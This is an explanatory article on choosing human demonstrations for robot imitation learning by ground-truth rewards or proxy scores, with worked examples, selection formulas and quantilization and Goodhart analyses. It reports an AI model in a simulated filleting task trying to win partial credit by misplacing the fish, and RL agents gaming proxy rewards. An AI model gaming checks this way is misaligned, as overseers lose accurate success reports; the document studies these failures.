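# Ground-Truth Rewards and Proxy Scores for Selecting Human Demonstrations in Imitation Learning

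## Demonstrations, behavior cloning and the scores used to choose data

Imitation learning is a type of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recorded examples of someone performing it. In robotics, a person usually steers a robot arm by remote control while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands. Training on these recordings produces a policy, a function that takes the current sensor readings and returns the next command. The usual reason for this approach, given by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, is that people often find it easier to show a robot a task than to program it or write a numerical objective for it.

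People differ in skill, so their demonstrations (recorded attempts at the task) differ in quality. Many teams therefore use a scoring function to assign each demonstration a number before training. They keep the demonstrations with high scores or give them more weight, and train a policy on the resulting data. They then run the policy many times and count how often it completes the task. In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this whole pipeline in simulation. For one task, placing a square nut on a rod, they started with 300 demonstrations by six operators of uneven skill and used various scores to select subsets of 75, 150 or 225. They trained a policy on each subset and ran every policy 200 times.

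The score can be the ground-truth reward, meaning the measure of task outcome that the experimenter treats as correct, such as a simulator's check that the nut is on the rod. More often it is a proxy that the team hopes will track the outcome, such as the length of the recording, the smoothness of the motion, or the output of a trained model. How much a team loses by using a proxy depends on how the training step uses the data.

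### States, actions and returns

At each time step $t$ a recording holds a state $s_t$, which describes the situation (joint angles, gripper opening, object positions or camera images), and an action $a_t$, the command the operator gave there. The whole sequence is a trajectory:

$$\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots,s_T)$$

A rollout, which is one run of a trained policy, yields a trajectory of the same form, so a single measure can apply to demonstrations and rollouts alike. The standard measure is the return, the sum of the rewards $r_t$ along the way:

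$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. Manipulation experiments commonly give a reward of 1 when the robot finishes the task and 0 before then. With $\gamma=1$, the return is then 1 for any success and 0 for any failure, so the expected return of a policy, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, is its probability of success. With a smaller $\gamma$, faster successes have higher returns. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with $\gamma=0.99$, where a success after 15 steps has a return of 0.86 and one after 17 steps has a return of 0.84.

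That small difference matters for choosing data because most demonstration sets contain only successes, and an undiscounted success check gives clean and clumsy successes the same score. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) set the return to 1 for success and −1 for failure, and every demonstration in their problem has a return of 1. They note that some of these demonstrations can still harm the policy.

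### What cloning copies

Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats the recorded states as inputs and the recorded actions as correct answers, and fits the policy by ordinary supervised learning. For $N$ demonstrations, where demonstration $i$ has $T_i$ steps, a common loss is the average negative log-probability of the recorded actions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1}\log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

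Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy $\pi_\theta$. The formula contains no reward, so the loss penalizes departures from bad and good actions in the same way.

A small example makes the consequence concrete. Ten people each record one attempt at picking up a nut, and all ten reach the same state, with the gripper just above it. Seven grasp the handle and lift. The other three grasp the slippery edge, drop the nut, return to the same state, grasp the edge again, drop it again, and only then take the handle. All ten attempts end in success. The data now hold 16 actions for this one state, 10 handle grasps and 6 edge grasps. If $p$ is the probability that the policy chooses the handle, the loss at this state is

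$$-\tfrac{1}{16}\left[10\log p+6\log(1-p)\right]$$

and its minimum lies at $p=10/16=0.625$. The cloned policy goes for the edge in more than a third of its attempts. The policy that would do the job best, $p=1$, has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to something the data contain. Only three operators in ten made the mistake, but they made it repeatedly, and the loss counts actions, not people.

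The loss affects how a policy goes wrong when demonstrations are mixed. Suppose people grasp the handle, at 0 cm, in some demonstrations and the edge, at 4 cm, in the rest. If the policy outputs a single position and is trained to minimize squared error, its best fit is the average, 1.5 cm, where nobody grasped. Policies that output a full distribution instead copy the proportion of each grasp in the demonstrations.

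*Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) traces the problem to the standard objective, which weights every state-action pair equally and so lets frequent behavior dominate. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that the derivation of the loss assumes the ideal demonstrations people meant to give, while the robot trains on the imperfect ones they gave.

Experiments with real operators show policies copying their demonstrators' speed. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained separate policies on recordings by experienced and inexperienced operators for the nut-and-rod task. Within a single grasp, the inexperienced operators took 1.74 times as long as the experienced ones to get from grasp to goal, and the policies cloned from them took 1.95 times as long as those cloned from the experienced group. With 100 demonstrations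 and a 25-second limit, the inexperienced group's policies succeeded in 35% of runs, against 55% for the experienced group's. With a 100-second limit, the figures were 52% and 57%, so on this task the inexperienced group's policies had mainly inherited slowness. The same study measured the counting effect in the example above. The inexperienced operators' recordings were 1.93 times as long on average, so they supplied 66% of the training sequences in a set with equal numbers of demonstrations from each group.

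Real policies do not always reproduce the proportions of behaviors in their data, as the policy in the idealized example does. Agia and colleagues trained a robot to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, using two demonstrations of sliding the bin for every one in which the operator first picked it up and moved it. The cloned policy slid the bin every time. When the experimenters shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding became unreliable, the policy failed in every run, although a third of its training data showed a method that worked.

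Errors also compound during a rollout. A small mistake takes the robot to a state that the demonstrators seldom visited, where the policy has little to copy and makes a larger mistake. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift, and it is one reason why a low cloning loss is weak evidence of a good policy. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) found a practical sign of this in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Success rates can swing considerably from one stage of training to the next, which makes the best checkpoint hard to pick.

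### Two jobs for a reward

Since the loss contains no reward, a reward can enter the pipeline in only two places. Before training it can choose the data, and after training it can judge the policy. Agia and colleagues write the ideal relation between the two as an optimization problem. Given a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, find the set $S$ of $k$ demonstrations whose removal leaves the best policy:

$$\max_{S\subseteq\mathcal{D},\ |S|=k} J(\pi_\theta)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta=\arg\min_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta';\mathcal{D}\setminus S)$$

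The reward enters this formula only through $J$, which evaluates the trained policy, and the choice of data follows from that evaluation. Searching all the possible selections is infeasible, because there are about $10^{89}$ ways to remove 150 demonstrations from 300 and each would require training and testing a policy. Scoring demonstrations individually is a shortcut around that search, even when the score is the ground-truth return, because the return measures the outcome of a demonstration and the formula concerns the outcomes of the policy trained on the selected demonstrations.

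Proxies stand in for the ground truth both in choosing data and in judging rollouts. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) groups proxies for choosing data by what they need. Some compare earlier recordings with a few demonstrations of the target task, some rate quality without running a policy, and others estimate a demonstration's influence on the trained policy, which requires either rollouts or heavy computation. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) describes a typical setup for judging rollouts, in which a rollout counts as a success if its learned score passes a threshold set on known successes, and the false-positive rate is measured on separate failures.

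One model can both select training data and detect failures. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on over a million robot and human trajectories to predict task progress and success from video. They used it to select relevant segments from unlabeled recordings. Averaged over two tasks, policies trained on those segments succeeded 4.5 times as often as policies trained on the best competing method's selection. They also used the model to detect failures in 100 real-robot trajectories, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms) of 0.81, against 0.74 for the next-best method.

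Robometer is much less reliable when the robot manipulates the wrong object. *CriticHack* (2026) applied it to 20,992 robot executions and found that it tended to score these failures higher than successes. The AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong-object failure, was 0.372, where 0.5 is chance. The mean score was 0.701 for wrong-object failures, 0.651 for successes and 0.137 for all other failures.

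An error of this kind changes the policy when the proxy is used to choose data, but an accurate test afterwards can still reveal the damage. If the proxy is used to judge the policy, the error distorts the reported result and leaves the policy unchanged. A team that used the same proxy for both would not catch the error, because any wrong-object recordings would pass the filter and the resulting wrong-object rollouts would count as successes.

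### Three ways to apply a score

Let $g_i$ be the score of demonstration $\tau_i$, with higher meaning better. The first rule keeps a fixed fraction $q$ of the data, where rank 1 is the highest score:

$$\mathcal{D}_q=\{\tau_i:\ \mathrm{rank}(g_i)\le qN\}$$

The second keeps everything that reaches a threshold $c$:

$$\mathcal{D}_c=\{\tau_i:\ g_i\ge c\}$$

Gammelli and colleagues present selection by fixed fraction and selection by threshold as one procedure, setting the threshold at whatever return the top $k$ percent of trajectories achieve. The two methods behave differently in practice. A fixed fraction sets the amount of training data in advance and depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order has no effect. With a fixed threshold, the amount of data varies, and the threshold is useful only if scores are comparable across tasks. The methods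 also handle ties differently. If the score is a plain success check and every demonstration succeeded, a threshold keeps them all, while a fixed fraction requires choosing among demonstrations with the same score.

The third rule discards nothing and multiplies each demonstration's part of the loss by a weight $w_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\sum_i w_iT_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1}\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),\qquad w_i=e^{g_i/\alpha}$$

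The exponential is one common choice. Murphy describes its use in offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed log of data with rewards attached), where the exponent contains an estimate of each action's future return. A large $\alpha$ makes the weights nearly equal, which approximates plain cloning, while a small one concentrates training on the few highest-scoring demonstrations. Weights of 0 and 1 reproduce the first two rules. Weighting uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order, so it places stricter requirements on a proxy than the other rules do.

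In the nut example, dropping the three clumsy demonstrations raises the probability of a handle grasp from 0.625 to 1. Giving them half weight raises it to 8.5/11.5, or about 0.74. Dropping them also discards three good handle grasps and whatever the operators did well afterwards. A score on single steps could remove the six edge grasps and keep the rest. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) selects both steps and whole demonstrations. It gives each time step weight 1 or 0 according to how feasible the demonstrated motion is, and uses a second threshold, on the longest unbroken run of infeasible steps, to decide whether to use the episode at all.

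### The basic comparison

To find out what a proxy is worth, an experimenter trains the same kind of policy on the same pool of demonstrations under three conditions. One policy trains on everything. Another trains on the subset that the proxy selects, and the last on the subset that privileged ground-truth labels select, usually called the oracle arm. The ground truth then judges all three by downstream success, the share of rollouts that complete the task. Two differences carry the result:

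$$\text{gain}=J_{\text{proxy}}-J_{\text{all}},\qquad \text{shortfall}=J_{\text{oracle}}-J_{\text{proxy}}$$

Training on all the demonstrations is a baseline that is easy to neglect and often the hardest to beat. In the nut-and-rod experiments of Xu and colleagues, a policy trained on the shortest half of the 300 demonstrations succeeded in 76.5% of rollouts. A random half, which controls for the smaller dataset, gave 70.7%, so selecting by length worked better than chance. Using all 300 gave 79.7%. On an easier task, moving a can between bins, the full set already reached 96.7%, so selection could add at most 3.3 points.

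How much selecting data can help depends on the task and the policy. Agia and colleagues found that about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance at lifting a cube, that removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on the nut-and-rod task, and that filtering helped on a harder two-arm task. When Mandlekar and colleagues added their least skilled operators' recordings to those of their most skilled on the nut-and-rod task, success fell from 58.7% to 46.7% for a plain cloned policy but rose from 66.0% to 73.3% for one with a memory of past observations. The rise is less certain than the fall, because each figure comes from three training runs and the spread on the mixed sets was about six points. Still, the same recordings clearly did not have the same value for both policies.

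Agia and colleagues use "oracle" for selection by ground-truth labels attached to the demonstrations, which in some tasks record the operator's skill. They describe the oracle as an approximate upper bound, but one of their own scores, which blends estimated influence on the policy with a quality measure, matched or passed it in several settings and beat it in three of five simulated cases. A score's shortfall from the oracle can therefore be negative. When it is, the labels were not the best basis for choosing the policy's training data, even if they described the demonstrations accurately.

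### Why the ground truth is missing outside simulators

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a few lines of code can check whether the task is done, at no cost per rollout. Such a check can be strict. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) describes a simulated fish-filleting task in which the frame of the fish must end up in a separate pan from the fillets. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model controlling the robot, put the uncut fist into the frame's pan to try to get partial credit. The check measured where the fillet meat was and gave no reward.

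A physical robot has no such record. It has camera images and readings from its own joints and gripper, and these can indicate success when the object is somewhere else. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) reproduced this problem in a simulator by giving each episode two labels. One was a flag computed from the robot's joint and gripper readings, like the simple check a real robot would use, and the other was the true outcome, taken from the object's position. In some episodes the flag indicated success but the object was not at its target. The study kept only episodes that the flag had passed, because a data-selection step would receive only those.

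People can supply the missing labels by watching, but this is slow. Agia and colleagues measured each simulated policy on 500 rollouts but each real one on only 25, and with so few, chance alone can move a success rate by ten points. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) notes that one line of earlier work on flawed demonstrations assumed a reward or a ranking for every recording in the dataset. Its own method needs only a success or failure label on rollouts, which an observer can give at a glance. Judging which of two successful demonstrations will train the better policy is much harder, even for someone who watched both, so real-robot projects tend to have people judge whether rollouts succeed and use proxy scores to choose demonstrations.

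## How errors in a score reach the cloned policy

Selecting demonstrations by a score raises the average quality of the training data if the score carries some information about quality. It also leaves fewer demonstrations, and a policy cloned from fewer examples copies them less accurately. Errors in the score reduce the gain in quality, but selection still discards just as many demonstrations.

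Let $\pi_q$ be the policy cloned from the kept fraction $q$, and let $\pi^D_q$ be an imaginary perfect copy of the behavior in the demonstrations that survived. Then

$$J(\pi_q)=J(\pi^D_q)-\big[J(\pi^D_q)-J(\pi_q)\big]$$

The first term depends on how good the kept demonstrations are. The bracketed term is the loss from imperfect copying, which depends mostly on how many demonstrations are kept.

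### The gain in average quality

Suppose each demonstration has a true quality, measured as the success rate of a policy that perfectly copies its way of doing the task. This differs from the demonstration's own outcome, because an operator can fumble and still succeed by luck, but a policy that copies the fumble will not succeed reliably. Across the dataset, quality has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and its correlation with the score is $\rho$.

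If score and quality are jointly normal, a demonstration whose score lies $x$ standard deviations above the average has an expected quality of $\mu+\rho\sigma x$. Keeping the top fraction $q$ means keeping every score above a cutoff $z$, chosen so that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$ with probability $q$. The average $x$ among the survivors is

$$i(q)=\frac{1}{q}\int_z^\infty x\,\varphi(x)\,dx=\frac{\varphi(z)}{q}$$

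where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The integral is easy because the derivative of $\varphi(x)$ is $-x\varphi(x)$. Selection therefore raises the average quality by

$$\Delta=\rho\,\sigma\,i(q)$$

Plant and animal breeders have long used this formula to predict the improvement from breeding only the best-scoring members of a population. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* derives $i(q)$, which breeders call the selection intensity, and *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* gives the full product.

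The gain is proportional to the correlation $\rho$, so at any kept fraction a score with $\rho = 0.3$ gives 30% of the gain from a perfect score. If $\rho$ is negative, selection causes a loss, which grows as selection becomes stricter. Selection intensity rises slowly as less data is kept. It is about 0.80 when half the data is kept and 1.27 when a quarter is kept, an increase of less than 60%.

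### The cost of fewer demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, bound the copying loss for a policy trained on the negative log-probability of the recorded actions. They call the demonstrator an expert but assume nothing about skill, so the result also covers a mixed pool of operators. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

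$$J(\pi^D)-J(\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $R$ is the largest possible total reward, which is 1 for a success check. Keeping a fraction $q$ of $N$ demonstrations makes $n=qN$, so the bound is proportional to $1/q$, and keeping half the demonstrations doubles it.

A pool of people does not always take the same action in the same state, and for a demonstrator who varies, the leading term of the bound becomes

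$$\sqrt{\frac{V\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

up to a constant. $V$ measures how much the expected outcome depends on which of the demonstrator's possible actions comes up. Operators who vary only between equally good grasps have $V=0$, and the faster rate returns. If some grasp the handle of a nut and others its slippery edge, $V$ is positive, and halving the data raises this term by about 41%. A filter that removed the edge grasps would also reduce $V$, a benefit that the formula for average quality leaves out.

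Both results are worst-case bounds, too loose to predict a success rate for a large neural network. They are useful here because they give the shape of the curve, a penalty of $c/q$ or $c/\sqrt q$. A team can estimate $c$ by training on random subsets of different sizes.

### Choosing the kept fraction

Take a dataset in which quality has a standard deviation of 10 points of success rate and the copying loss is $2/q$ points. Training on everything already costs 2 points, so the net gain over no selection is

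$$10\,\rho\,i(q)-\left(\frac{2}{q}-2\right)$$

The table compares an oracle, whose score is the true quality ($\rho=1$), with a weak proxy ($\rho=0.3$). The last column gives the correlation at which the benefit of selection just offsets the loss of data.

| Kept fraction $q$ | $i(q)$ | Added data cost | Net gain, oracle | Net gain, proxy | Break-even $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.195 | 0.2 | +1.7 | +0.4 | 0.11 |
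| 0.75 | 0.424 | 0.7 | +3.6 | +0.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.798 | 2.0 | +6.0 | +0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.271 | 6.0 | +6.7 | −2.2 | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 1.755 | 18.0 | −0.5 | −12.7 | none |

At $q=0.25$, the oracle gains 6.7 points, while the proxy loses 2.2. The proxy's selection still raises average demonstration quality by 3.8 points, but discarding the other data loses 6. At $q=0.1$, even the oracle loses points.

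Setting the derivative of the net gain to zero gives the best kept fraction. With a data cost of $c/q$, the condition is

$$\varphi(z)-zq=\frac{c}{\rho\sigma}$$

The left side falls as the cutoff rises, so a larger right side calls for a lower cutoff and a larger kept fraction. For the oracle, the right side is 0.2, and the best choice is to keep about 31% of the data, for a gain of 6.9 points. For the proxy, it is 0.67, and the best choice is to keep about 68%, for a gain of 0.6 points. A weak proxy therefore calls for gentler selection and yields a much smaller gain even at the best cutoff. A narrower spread of quality has the same effect as a weaker correlation, so a team should select as gently with a good score on operators of nearly equal skill as with a poor score on a varied group.

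The slower rate changes the numbers but not the ordering. With a data penalty of $2/\sqrt q$, keeping a quarter of the data adds only 2 points to the penalty, and the proxy gains 1.8 points instead of losing 2.2. The best fractions fall to about 0.06 for the oracle and 0.29 for the proxy. A team that does not know how much discarding data hurts its policy cannot tell from the correlation alone whether a given cutoff will help.

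The nut-and-rod results of Xu and colleagues give rough values for $c$ and $\rho\sigma$. Going from all 300 demonstrations to a random half lowered the success rate by 9.0 points, which implies $c=9$ at the faster rate. Choosing the shortest half instead of a random half raised it by 5.8 points, which implies $\rho\sigma\approx7.3$. With these values, the best fraction to keep is about 0.88 and the predicted gain is less than half a point. The slower rate gives a fraction of about 0.92 and an even smaller gain. Each success rate comes from 200 rollouts and has a standard error of about 3 points, so the fit is crude and an experiment of that size could not detect the predicted gain. The fit still suggests why selecting by length could beat a random choice of the same size but do worse than using all the demonstrations.

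### Dropping compared with repairing

A cleaner test of the harm from discarding demonstrations would keep the same flagged demonstrations in one condition and drop them in another. Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, using policies that follow written instructions. They looked for demonstrations with sound motion but the wrong instruction, such as a recording of someone picking up a bottle labeled "place bottle in box". They corrupted the instructions of 30% of 1,260 real-robot demonstrations, ran a detector over the full set, and either dropped the flagged recordings or replaced their instructions with ones the detector proposed.

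The policy trained on the corrupted set succeeded in 73.8% of its 80 rollouts. Dropping the flagged demonstrations raised this to 78.8%, and relabeling them raised it to 90.0%. On the placing task, which demands the most precise control, the success rate was 50% with the corrupted set, 40% after dropping, and 65% after relabeling. Holk and colleagues attribute the low result after dropping to lost examples of low-level control, but each placing figure comes from 20 rollouts, so 40% and 50% differ by only two rollouts. Overall, relabeling beat dropping by nine rollouts in 80. It also did better with a second detector, at 85.0% against 67.5%.

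The detector had an AUROC of 0.996 on this dataset, so detection was not the main obstacle. An accurate detector can still be a poor selector. In the same study's simulated tests, dropping the flagged data raised success from 58.7% to 77.5% on tasks where the policy needed the instruction to know what to do. On tasks where the scene alone made the goal clear, success went from 86.2% to 83.2%, a difference well within the spread between training runs. The wrong labels had done little harm there, so removing them did little to make up for the lost data.

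Most quality filters have no equivalent of relabeling, because a clumsy grasp can't be edited into a clean one. Still, the comparison shows that a flagged demonstration can contain useful data, which favors lowering its weight or selecting individual steps over discarding the whole demonstration.

### How a fixed set of demonstrations limits the damage

Random errors lower $\rho$ and waste data. An error that favors a particular behavior does something worse, because selection then makes that behavior more common. There is a limit to how much more common. If a share $p$ of the $N$ demonstrations contains the behavior, then at most $pN$ of the $qN$ survivors can contain it, so its share after selection is at most

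$$\frac{pN}{qN}=\frac{p}{q}$$

Keeping a fraction $q$ of the demonstrations can make a behavior at most $1/q$ times as frequent. If 2% of operators push the nut against the rod hard enough to damage the gripper, a proxy that scores this pushing highly can raise their share of the data to 8% when a quarter of it is kept, and to 20% when a tenth is kept.

Jessica Taylor introduced this idea in 2016 for AI agents in general. Her quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution, such as those a human might take, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of taking the best one. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. Selecting demonstrations and cloning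 them approximates a quantilizer, with the operators' behavior as the trusted distribution.

The cloning loss is summed over time steps, so $q$ is the share of steps kept. A filter that keeps the shortest half of the demonstrations therefore keeps less than half of the steps. If demonstrations are weighted instead of filtered, the factor $1/q$ becomes the largest weight divided by the average weight over steps, which can be very large when the weights are exponential and the scores vary widely.

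Selecting single steps loosens the limit much further. If a filter keeps the better half of the actions in every state, each action becomes at most twice as likely, but a particular sequence of ten actions can become $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely. Step-level selection can therefore assemble a clean execution that no operator demonstrated, or a bad one from actions that were harmless in their original recordings.

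### What the bound guarantees, and a test of it

A limit on frequency limits harm only if the proxy never underestimates true performance, a condition worked out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019). If such a proxy overestimates performance by an average of $k$ over all the demonstrations, it overestimates by an average of at most $k/q$ over the selected fraction $q$. For example, if the average overestimate is 3 points over the full set, it is at most 12 points over the best-scoring quarter.

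The guarantee weakens when the proxy also underestimates. Overestimates of some demonstrations can then cancel underestimates of others, so the average error over the full set looks small. Selection undoes this cancellation by keeping the overestimated demonstrations and discarding the underestimated ones. Carey shows that if the underestimates are unbounded, plain imitation of the whole set is the only strategy with a guarantee. In robotics, success rates lie between 0 and 100%, so the errors are always bounded, though the bound may be too loose to be useful.

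Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations and a deliberately poor proxy for each. In Mountain Car, where a car must climb out of a valley, the proxy was how far right the car had moved. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot must move forward, the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, while the true objective penalized trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Carey ranked the demonstrations by the proxy, cloned the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%, and compared these policies with one cloned from all the demonstrations and one trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy.

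Selection followed by cloning beat reinforcement learning on all three tasks, but it beat plain cloning only in Hopper. There, the policy cloned from the top 1% did substantially better than plain cloning, while milder selection did not help much. In the other two tasks, selection did somewhat worse than using all the data. Video Pinball was the one task where the theory gave a guarantee, but it had only 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% was about four recordings. Hopper had ten times as many demonstrations. Having less data to train on probably accounts for part of the difference, and the guarantee does not cover this effect because it describes an ideal quantilizer, not a network trained on a handful of examples.

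### Why reinforcement learning on the same proxy can do worse

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase a reward, without tying the policy to what people did. A behavior that no demonstration contains has $p=0$, and selection leaves it at zero, but a learner that explores can find the behavior and come to do it every time. Carey's learners did this. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and both earned a high proxy reward.

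More optimization can also cause abrupt shifts in behavior. Pan et al. (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call these shifts phase transitions and warn that they make AI systems hard to monitor for safety. A selection step does not have these shifts, since it outputs a subset of a list that people can read.

Reinforcement learning often penalizes the KL divergence, an average measure of how far the trained policy has moved from a starting policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. By choosing behaviors with extreme errors slightly more often, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and doing no better on the true objective. The penalty stays small because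 those behaviors are still rare. Selection cannot fail in this way, because the $1/q$ limit applies to each behavior separately, however rare it is.

### Heavy tails

Selection can still go wrong within its limit. This is usually called Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the case closest to this one, in which someone keeps the top fraction of options by a proxy equal to the true value plus an independent error. It finds that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution.

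When the true value and the error are both normally distributed, the average true value keeps rising as selection tightens, as the gain formula predicts. The result changes if the true value has a ceiling, as a success rate does, and the error follows a power law, which makes very large errors fairly common. The average true value then rises at first but falls sharply back to its level without selection, because the strictest cutoffs keep the options with the largest errors. For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least about $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$ of the options, which is roughly half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Kwa and colleagues prove that as the cutoff rises without limit, the gain also grows without limit if the errors are light-tailed and the true value has no ceiling, but vanishes if the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed.

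These results describe extreme selection, and a team that keeps half of 300 demonstrations is not selecting nearly that strictly. At ordinary kept fractions, errors that depend on the true quality matter more. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyzes two such cases. If quality and error are jointly normal, dependence between them does little harm as long as quality varies more than the error, because the score and quality then stay positively correlated. In the other case, the worst options have the largest errors, and stricter selection drives the true value toward its minimum instead of back to its average. Robometer made an error of this second kind in *CriticHack*, where it gave wrong-object failures a higher average score than successes. A strict cutoff would favor such failures in a dataset that contained them.

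Even in the harmless normal case, measuring the correlation on the selected data can mislead, because selection narrows the range of scores and so weakens the correlation. With $\rho=0.3$ and a quarter of the data kept, the correlation within the selected data is about 0.15. A team that measured it there would conclude that the score was about half as good as it is.

### Lost coverage

The gain formula averages the quality of individual demonstrations and does not account for variety, which a policy needs because the object can start in different places. Suppose the nut begins near the rod in half the demonstrations and far from it in the other half, and the operators are equally skilled in both. The far demonstrations take longer, so a filter that keeps the shortest half keeps only near starts, and the resulting policy has no training data for far ones. Near starts have doubled in frequency,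 which the $1/q$ limit allows, but the limit applies only to increases, so it does not prevent far starts from falling from half the data to none.

Foster and colleagues' bound does not cover this loss either, because it assumes that the demonstrations begin in the same mix of situations as the test rollouts. A random subset preserves that mix on average, but a subset chosen by score does so only if the score is unrelated to the starting situation. Ranking the near and far recordings separately would fix the problem in this example. In general, a demonstration's value depends on which others are kept. Influence scores, which estimate a demonstration's effect on the trained policy, can only partly capture this dependence.

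### Policies that drift from their data

The $1/q$ limit applies to the training data, not to the policy the robot runs. An older analysis, which Foster and colleagues review, accounts for compounding errors by multiplying the policy's error rate per step by the number of steps. By that analysis, a policy that departs from the demonstrator in 0.1% of states could fail up to 20 percentage points more often on a 200-step task. Foster and colleagues showed that this multiplication by the number of steps is unnecessary when the policy is trained with log loss and uses the same parameters at every step. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap between the policy's performance and the demonstrator's did not grow with the length of the task.

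Their main result assumes that the learner's set of possible policies includes the demonstrator's. In those tests the demonstrators were trained policies. A person teleoperating a robot may use depth perception or memory that the robot's policy lacks, and then no choice of parameters lets the policy reproduce what the person did. The policy's error no longer shrinks to zero with more data, and the error that remains depends on how the network approximates the behavior it can't reproduce.

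A policy can also commit to the majority behavior in its data, as Agia and colleagues' bin-tucking policy did. Sliding made up two-thirds of its demonstrations. A biased score that raised that share to 80% would not have changed the policy's choice, but one that cut it to 40% could have reversed it.

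## What counts as ground truth for a human demonstration

The selection formulas treat the true quality of a demonstration as a known number. Researchers have to record something in its place, and papers use "ground truth" for three different things. The first is the outcome of the recording, either its return or a success check. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025), for example, sorted demonstrations by true return and trained on the best or worst 60% to 90% of them. The second is a label that people assign, usually a rating of the operator's skill. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, used such ratings both to grade selection methods and to define their oracle arm. The third is the demonstration's effect on the policy trained with it, which is how *Quality over Quantity* (2026) defines data quality.

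The same recording can rate differently by outcome, operator skill label and effect on the policy. Suppose an inexperienced operator drops the nut, picks it up again and places it on the rod. The outcome is a full success, but the operator has the lowest skill label. The recording could help or hurt the policy, because it contains both a bad grasp and a useful recovery.

### Outcomes and luck

The outcome of one attempt depends on what the operator did and on chance. Suppose 100 people each record a demonstration that consists of a single choice. Fifty take a safe action that always gives a reward of 2. The other 50 take a gamble that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. If five gambles succeed, which is the expected number, a ranking by return puts those five first, the 50 safe demonstrations next and the 45 failed gambles last.

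Keeping the top five therefore keeps only gambles. The cloned policy gambles every time and earns 1 on average, while a policy cloned from all 100 demonstrations gambles half the time and earns 1.5. The result changes with the number kept:

| Demonstrations kept | Safe actions | Gambles | Average payoff of the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 1.50 |
| 25 | 20 | 5 | 1.80 |
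| 55 | 50 | 5 | 1.91 |
| 75 | 50 | 25 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 1.50 |

Selection helps as long as it keeps more than 10 demonstrations, and it works best at 55, where it discards exactly the losing gambles. No cutoff gets the clone to 2, because the lucky gambles outrank every safe action. The return does correlate with quality here, at about 0.23. The formula for normally distributed scores predicts a gain of 0.24 from keeping the top 5%, but doing so actually causes a loss of 0.5, because rare large payoffs don't follow a normal distribution.

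A plain success check can also accept bad choices that succeeded by luck. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which most demonstrators choose badly. If, for illustration, 10 people take an action that succeeds 90% of the time and 90 people take one that succeeds 10% of the time, each group produces nine successes. A policy cloned from those 18 successes takes the good action half the time and succeeds in 50% of its attempts. Copying everyone would give 18%, and always taking the good action would give 90%.

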